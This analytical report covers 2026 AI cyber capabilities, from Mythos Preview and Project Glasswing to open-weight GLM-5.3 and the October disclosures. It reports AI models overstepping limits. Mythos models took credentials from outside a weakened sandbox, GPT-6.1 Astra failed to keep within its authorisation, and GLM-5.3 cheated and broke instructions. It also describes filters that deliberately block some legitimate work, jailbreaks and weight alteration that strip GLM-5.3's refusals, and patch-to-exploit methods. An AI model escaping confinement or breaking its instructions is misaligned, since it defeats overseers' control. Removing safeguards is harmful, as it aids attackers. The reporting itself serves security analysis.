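The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with exploring it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level puzzles, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden text, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

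The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but did not claim that it could defeat a well-defended one. In this first evaluation, the model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. Glasswing partners used a stronger version, which later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

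Two new academic benchmarks tested exploit writing more directly. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must write an exploit. Software scores the result on 16 abilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached this level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the standard tools, though one did so twice with its own tools.

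ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, with a limit of two hours per flaw and some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including attacks that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts for their benchmark. In a third test, on 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model.

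In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model starts with a known flaw. Real attackers are in the same position whenever a software company publishes a patch, because the patch reveals the flaw and many users have not yet installed it. The results therefore suggest that users will have much less time to install updates once such models are common.

### Whether the danger was overstated

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI says this is because some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others relied on tests on which both models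 scored close to the maximum.

The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had just given away a great deal of usage, and people who search harder will find more flaws with any competent tool. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided.

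Results also varied by program. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools he had already used. The Firefox result is stronger evidence of progress because an earlier Claude model had already searched that code, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

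Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, but was not clearly better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it simply untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist and gave even odds that it was right.

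If Epoch AI is right, attackers could already search for many of the flaws with tools they had, but withholding the model denied them an easier way to turn those flaws into attacks. Defenders benefit from this only if they repair the flaws in the meantime.

### Ten thousand flaws and far fewer repairs

Anthropic said in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were this severe. The update gives no total for how many the partners confirmed or fixed. Some seem to have worked quickly, since Mozilla fixed its 271 and the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual.

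Anthropic published fuller figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these serious ones. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

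*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for all severity levels on the same day. Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for 2 November, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
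| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early, as maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. By November that explanation no longer applied to the older reports. At least 967 of the flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch more than five months later, even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by that date. Some of the 967 may have been false alarms or not worth fixing, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing.

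The main obstacle is a shortage of people to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, report it to the maintainers, and design and test a repair. Anthropic said that verification, disclosure and patching now limited progress, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, so maintainers had to do some of the checking themselves.

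Garrity (2026) gives further reasons for caution in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which examines Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, and it listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anybody can repeat these counts. His most striking figure, that maintainers had fixed only 0.8 per cent of 26,153 findings, is less fair to them because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings.

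Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that many defenders needed staff and authority over the code more than a stronger model. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it offered $35 million in credits, mainly for securing open-source software.

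A published patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not count installations. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security organisations said they expected attackers with AI to overwhelm many organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Glasswing probably did the most good at large software companies, which could repair their products and distribute updates automatically. Most of the flaws it found in software maintained by volunteers were still unfixed after the first six months. There is no public evidence that attackers abandoned any plans because defenders had a better model.

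### How long people expected the lead to last

On launch day, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up with the leading closed ones in finding bugs. That would be early October 2026. He told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that criminals could then use the open-weight models without leaving traces for the police.

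Anthropic's forecasts gave slightly longer timelines and concerned a different event. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that models of this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that these companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

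Stamos could therefore be right about bug finding and Anthropic about the full range of abilities. Epoch AI also thought Mythos Preview's advantage was least certain in bug finding, so others had less to catch up on there. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, later matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark, which is not enough to settle either forecast.

Measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) made forecasts of short timelines plausible. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both exceeded these trends by a wide margin, though it could not tell whether progress had permanently accelerated.

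Nothing suggests that withholding Mythos Preview caused rivals to pursue the same abilities. Its cyber skills came from general progress in programming and reasoning, which every leading developer already wanted for commercial reasons. The announcement may have encouraged rivals by showing what was possible, but a full release would have shown the same thing. With AlphaFold 3, by contrast, users who could not get what they wanted helped pay for a substitute.

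### From a closed list to vetted customers

On 9 June, two months after the launch, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Its filters redirected certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Opus 4.8. A week earlier, the company had said that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

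These positions conflict less than they seem to. It is hard to let a security team test its own network while stopping an intruder from attacking it, because the two may send nearly identical requests. Fable 5 avoided much of this difficulty by blocking both kinds of request. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately cautious and expected to block some legitimate work.

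Anthropic offered Glasswing participants Mythos 5, a version without some of these restrictions. A US government order interrupted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later that month. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a way to share the model's results without sharing the model. A business customer could have Mythos 5 scan its code through Claude Security and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products on similar terms. This arrangement reduces misuse but does not rule it out, because a list of flaws can still help someone who has stolen another company's code.

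In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into a trusted access scheme with three levels. Security professionals apply for the level that suits their work, and approved applicants face fewer blocks. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic later made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted organisations at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price it had planned for Mythos Preview.

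Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in early testing its filters blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than those of its predecessor. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust, but it has a commercial interest in frustrating fewer customers. The number of blocked requests also doesn't measure how many harmful ones got through.

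By then Anthropic was relying more on filters than on withholding models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares how well models rediscover known vulnerabilities. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1 and 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Ordinary customers can use Opus 5.5 only with the safeguards on. Anyone who found a reliable way around its filters would have a model that did better on this test than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had shortly before reserved for vetted organisations.

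### OpenAI restricts one model and shelves another

OpenAI adopted similar limits. According to AppSec Santa (2026), the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, and the press pointed out that it had recently criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. OpenAI also gave vetted researchers a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 to find bugs and study malware.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. *Path to Astra* identified it as the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk under OpenAI's safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This arrangement, like the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, let the company sell the model widely while withholding its most dangerous uses from most people.

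It is hard to say how far OpenAI's restricted models differ from Anthropic's. On one test of complete attacks, Anthropic lists scores of 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, but the two companies' models did not face the same tasks.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI was worried about what the model might do on its own while working for an honest customer, so checking customers' identities would not have solved the problem.

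The two decisions therefore need different evidence of success. Restricting Astra's cyber features is useful only until attackers have a substitute. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra prevents harm by that model no matter what rivals publish, and the reason for shelving it ends when OpenAI can make the model stay within its limits. Counting the shelving as an attempt to stop proliferation would exaggerate how often developers withhold models for that purpose.

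Anthropic's models have misbehaved in similar ways. The company tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Even carefully vetted defenders therefore took some risk in using Mythos 5.

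### Publicity, profit and unequal protection

Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The complaint is partly justified, since the company benefits when customers believe its model is uniquely powerful. But publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding. The hash does not reveal the details but lets others check later that the company has not changed them. It cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, and Garrity found the largest discrepancies on those points. The case for caution was still much stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because a government institute and academic researchers had measured the dangerous ability.

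The charge of commercial advantage is harder to answer. Axios describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access, and security companies rushing to build the best models into their products. A company that Anthropic or OpenAI approves can offer its customers something that an excluded competitor cannot. Both developers can also charge for the restricted models while they consider selling shares to the public. Anthropic gave participants free use and donated money to open-source groups. It also suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run such work, but it was still choosing the users itself when it released Mythos 5.2.

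Access was also very uneven. In June about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The best argument for the small list is that a few companies write software that billions of people use. A hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the hospital has no access to Mythos Preview. But it still has to install the update, and Microsoft will not repair the hospital's own programs or a badly configured network. The organisations that most need help with such problems are often the least able to apply for vetted access or employ anyone who could use it.

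Reserving the model also concentrated risk in one company. Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer added that thieves had much more reason to steal Anthropic's weights; its writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Slow repairs increase the risk, because the company also holds records of thousands of unfixed flaws. A thief who copied those records could attack the software without obtaining the model.

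## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: how quickly downloadable models caught up

Withholding Mythos Preview could protect unrepaired software only until somebody published a comparable model that anyone could download. Z.ai came close to doing so within five months. It released GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate an intrusion, on 16 June 2026. By early September it had also published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is much better at building exploits. Evaluators disagree about how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview, partly because they measure the gap differently.

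### How to compute a capability lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, an evaluator gives them all the same tasks and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time from that model's release to the open model's release.

This figure shows how long after closed models an open model reached its current abilities. It does not show how long open models will take to match newer closed models. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in March and 80 in April, and an open model scores 50 in July, a lag of four months. If open models then improve by 5 points a month, they will reach 80 the following January, nine months after the closed model did.

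AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

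AISI also ran both open models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

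AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on two models, so the gap has probably narrowed, but by an uncertain amount. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

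The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calculated the lag differently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points below it solves the task about 24 per cent of the time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, a lag of four months, and to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

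### Why the tests disagree

Some tests are too easy to reveal a gap between models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6 per cent of one set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview solved 99.5 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the open model had caught up. But on ExploitBench, the test built on old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

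Developers can also prepare their models for public tests. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 scored roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI rated it well below even the older Opus 4.6.

The lag also depends on whether models are finding flaws or exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) had already cited the cyber abilities of its predecessor, GLM-5.1, as evidence that Chinese models were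 no longer always inferior. Both results are consistent with CAISI's low score for GLM-5.2 on exploit writing, where Mythos Preview's advantage was also clearest.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it writes exploits. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, tied with GLM-5.3 on a general index of nine benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But when the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 still scored 32.2 per cent when Z.ai ran ExploitBench, because the benchmark gives credit for earlier steps such as crashing the program. A regulator who saw only that score might wrongly think Kimi K3 was more than halfway to matching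 Mythos Preview.

AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a small budget could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. In practice, a model may fail at the same step every time, in which case extra attempts add little.

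Safeguards also complicate the comparison. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their outer filters to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. An attacker without vetted access could therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful than a frontier model, even though it is four months behind.

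### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai put the model in many simulated workspaces, gave it long tasks and rewarded it for success. The company needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them. A separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts.

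Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how much the training improved exploit writing. The table gives Z.ai's own results and the scores it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

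| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, exploits in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, exploits in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai made these gains within two months of releasing GLM-5.2, so anyone who downloaded that model in June already had the most expensive part of GLM-5.3. AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as published, and such tests can't measure what further training might add. To do the same, an outsider would still have needed the workspaces, the graders, a lot of computing power and people who knew how to use them. Even so, GLM-5.3 is a real example of Toner's worry that a new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking, although the developer itself did the work.

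Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters on the day of the announcement, wrote that these safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. A few launch partners got early access. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

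The two weeks would have ended around 28 August, and the weights were available on Hugging Face by 6 September. Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released. The delay gave its partners two weeks to look for flaws, but maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix just one.

Z.ai advertised the model as an alternative to Anthropic's restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. It offered to audit selected open-source projects and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws. The Chinese security company 360 had made a similar pitch in June, when it claimed its system equalled Mythos. Anthropic's restrictions gave competitors a selling point, but they probably did not cause the work on GLM-5.3, because Z.ai was already improving a general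 coding model and had commercial reasons to continue.

### Whether it matched Mythos Preview

On 29 September Anthropic declared that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) bases this claim on Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The success rates differ by 1.5 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 2.4 points, so the test does not distinguish between the two models.

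Other results show a wider gap or are less certain. In 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 had no successes. These counts are too small to rank the top two. On ExploitGym, Z.ai reported 105 successes in two hours on 869 tasks (12 per cent), while Anthropic had reported 157 on 898 tasks for Mythos Preview (17 per cent). The companies ran the test differently, so the gap is only approximate.

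Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. With less than an hour of human attention over a day, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two published flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. These demonstrations show that an expert can get such results with the models, but they provide little evidence about what a beginner could do.

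Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models, is considering a share sale and wants governments to test powerful models, including successors to GLM-5.3. But government evaluations support its main point. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions. Evaluators therefore have to check how the model reached an answer before counting it as a success.

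Epoch AI found a longer lag than CAISI did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 4 |
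| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI, cited by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6–7 |

By CAISI's estimate, GLM-5.3 had roughly reached the level that closed models attained with Mythos Preview, but by Epoch AI's it had not. CAISI's four-month lag puts GLM-5.3, in mid-August, level with the closed models of mid-April, just after Mythos Preview was announced. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months puts it level with those of January or February, when Opus 4.6 was new or not yet out. The ExploitBench tie supports CAISI's estimate for writing browser exploits, but an average over many skills may still favour Epoch AI's.

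If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview closely enough, withholding Mythos Preview delayed public access to this level of ability by at most five months, from 7 April to early September. Otherwise, the delay had not ended by the autumn. Stamos had given open models six months to catch up at finding bugs, and by Z.ai's own measurement GLM-5.3 did so about a month sooner. Anthropic predicted in May that models of this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, but in September it said the first had arrived in under four.

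### What a downloaded copy allows

GLM-5.3 refuses direct malicious requests, but Anthropic got around its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The 100 per cent figure came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken the refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90 per cent to 3 per cent or less, and the model kept most of its general ability. Several outside developers published altered copies within days of the launch.

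Anthropic says that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models. Nobody outside the company can alter Claude's weights, so part of the difference reflects how Anthropic distributes its models, not the quality of its safety training. Closed models also have weaknesses, though their developers can repair them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

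Running a private copy takes far more memory than a home computer has. The model has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte each the weights take up about 750 gigabytes. A criminal may find it easier to rent the model. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai monitors users of its own service, but an attacker can avoid that by renting machines and running an altered copy.

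### From a published repair to an exploit

In October Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn published security repairs into attacks. Software companies often publish a repair in their source code before it reaches users' machines, and during this "patch gap" an attacker can study the repair to learn about the flaw. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* says the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a particular version of the Firefox browser and the code changes Mozilla had published since. The model had to identify which changes repaired security flaws and build an attack from them.

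GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 in computing each time. The attacks would have let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a prepared website. They relied partly on published repairs, but the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) explains that in every case the model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's sandbox. Epoch AI told Mozilla about that flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in the version of 27 October.

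The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. The six Firefox successes also shared the sandbox flaw, so they are not six independent tests of the model's ability to break browsers. Epoch AI advised software companies to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, and to avoid publishing several repairs together if an attacker could combine them. Attackers could use even the repairs that came out of Project Glasswing against people who postpone updates.

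### The October disclosures

Between 16 and 23 October, five serious security problems became public, and people in the industry began talking about "Black October". *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, follows what happened to each.

| Problem | Repaired or blocked | Attacks known about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the PHP web language | 21 October | Attempts widespread; 24 firewalls taken over |
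| Brotli, a decompression tool used by Node.js and others | 21 October | Officially listed as exploited; few details |
| Plex Media Server, four flaws | Early August | Confirmed, with crypto-mining software installed |
| GitLab, a platform for storing and building software | 21 October | None reported, though attackers tried an earlier flaw |
| Weak certificate keys at eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

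PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, so PHP2Shell caused the most alarm. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that details leaked before the patch was ready and that volunteers did much of the urgent repair work. The head of Cloudflare said the company saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions later, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

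Far fewer attacks succeeded. By 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. Two days later the security company Dream Research reported that an intruder had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over the 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. PHP2Shell is hard to exploit because an attack has to suit how each server arranges its memory. Researchers also repeated a recorded Brotli attack 50 times in a laboratory, and it failed at the last stage every time.

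Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* makes the general point that a rise in reported flaws does not mean an equal rise in successful attacks. Many administrators acted quickly, and about two-thirds of the machines exposed to PHP2Shell were safe within a week. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one unsafe machine.

Closed models did much of the work of finding the PHP flaws. The security company Calif found them in early August with its own experts and advanced tools from OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found them independently with AI. Specialists had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024 but had thought them too complicated to exploit. Z.ai had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights when Calif built its first exploits, so PHP2Shell could not have come from the downloadable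 model.

It is harder to say what the attackers used. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall intruder's servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Attackers began attacking Plex more than two months after the repair and about a day after a researcher published a description of the flaws. They could have done so without AI. Hacktron tested whether models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Leading closed models took hours, and the open models it tried failed.

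In August, Dream reported that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model. The attack came before GLM-5.3's weights were available. The public record therefore includes successful attacks, AI-assisted discovery and a laboratory demonstration with an open model, but no confirmed case of GLM-5.3 causing serious harm.

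### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but saw them as an acceleration of an existing trend. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, and saw little public sign of change more than a month after its weights appeared.

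On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. When critics told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, he quoted Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software. Some safety researchers, he acknowledged, had described this period reasonably.

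Lambert's observation about September is stronger than the inference he draws from it about April. When GLM-5.3 appeared, large companies had already spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool before the companies had done that work. But this objection applies mainly to companies that repaired their software quickly. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November, so much volunteer-run software would have been about as exposed in April as in September.

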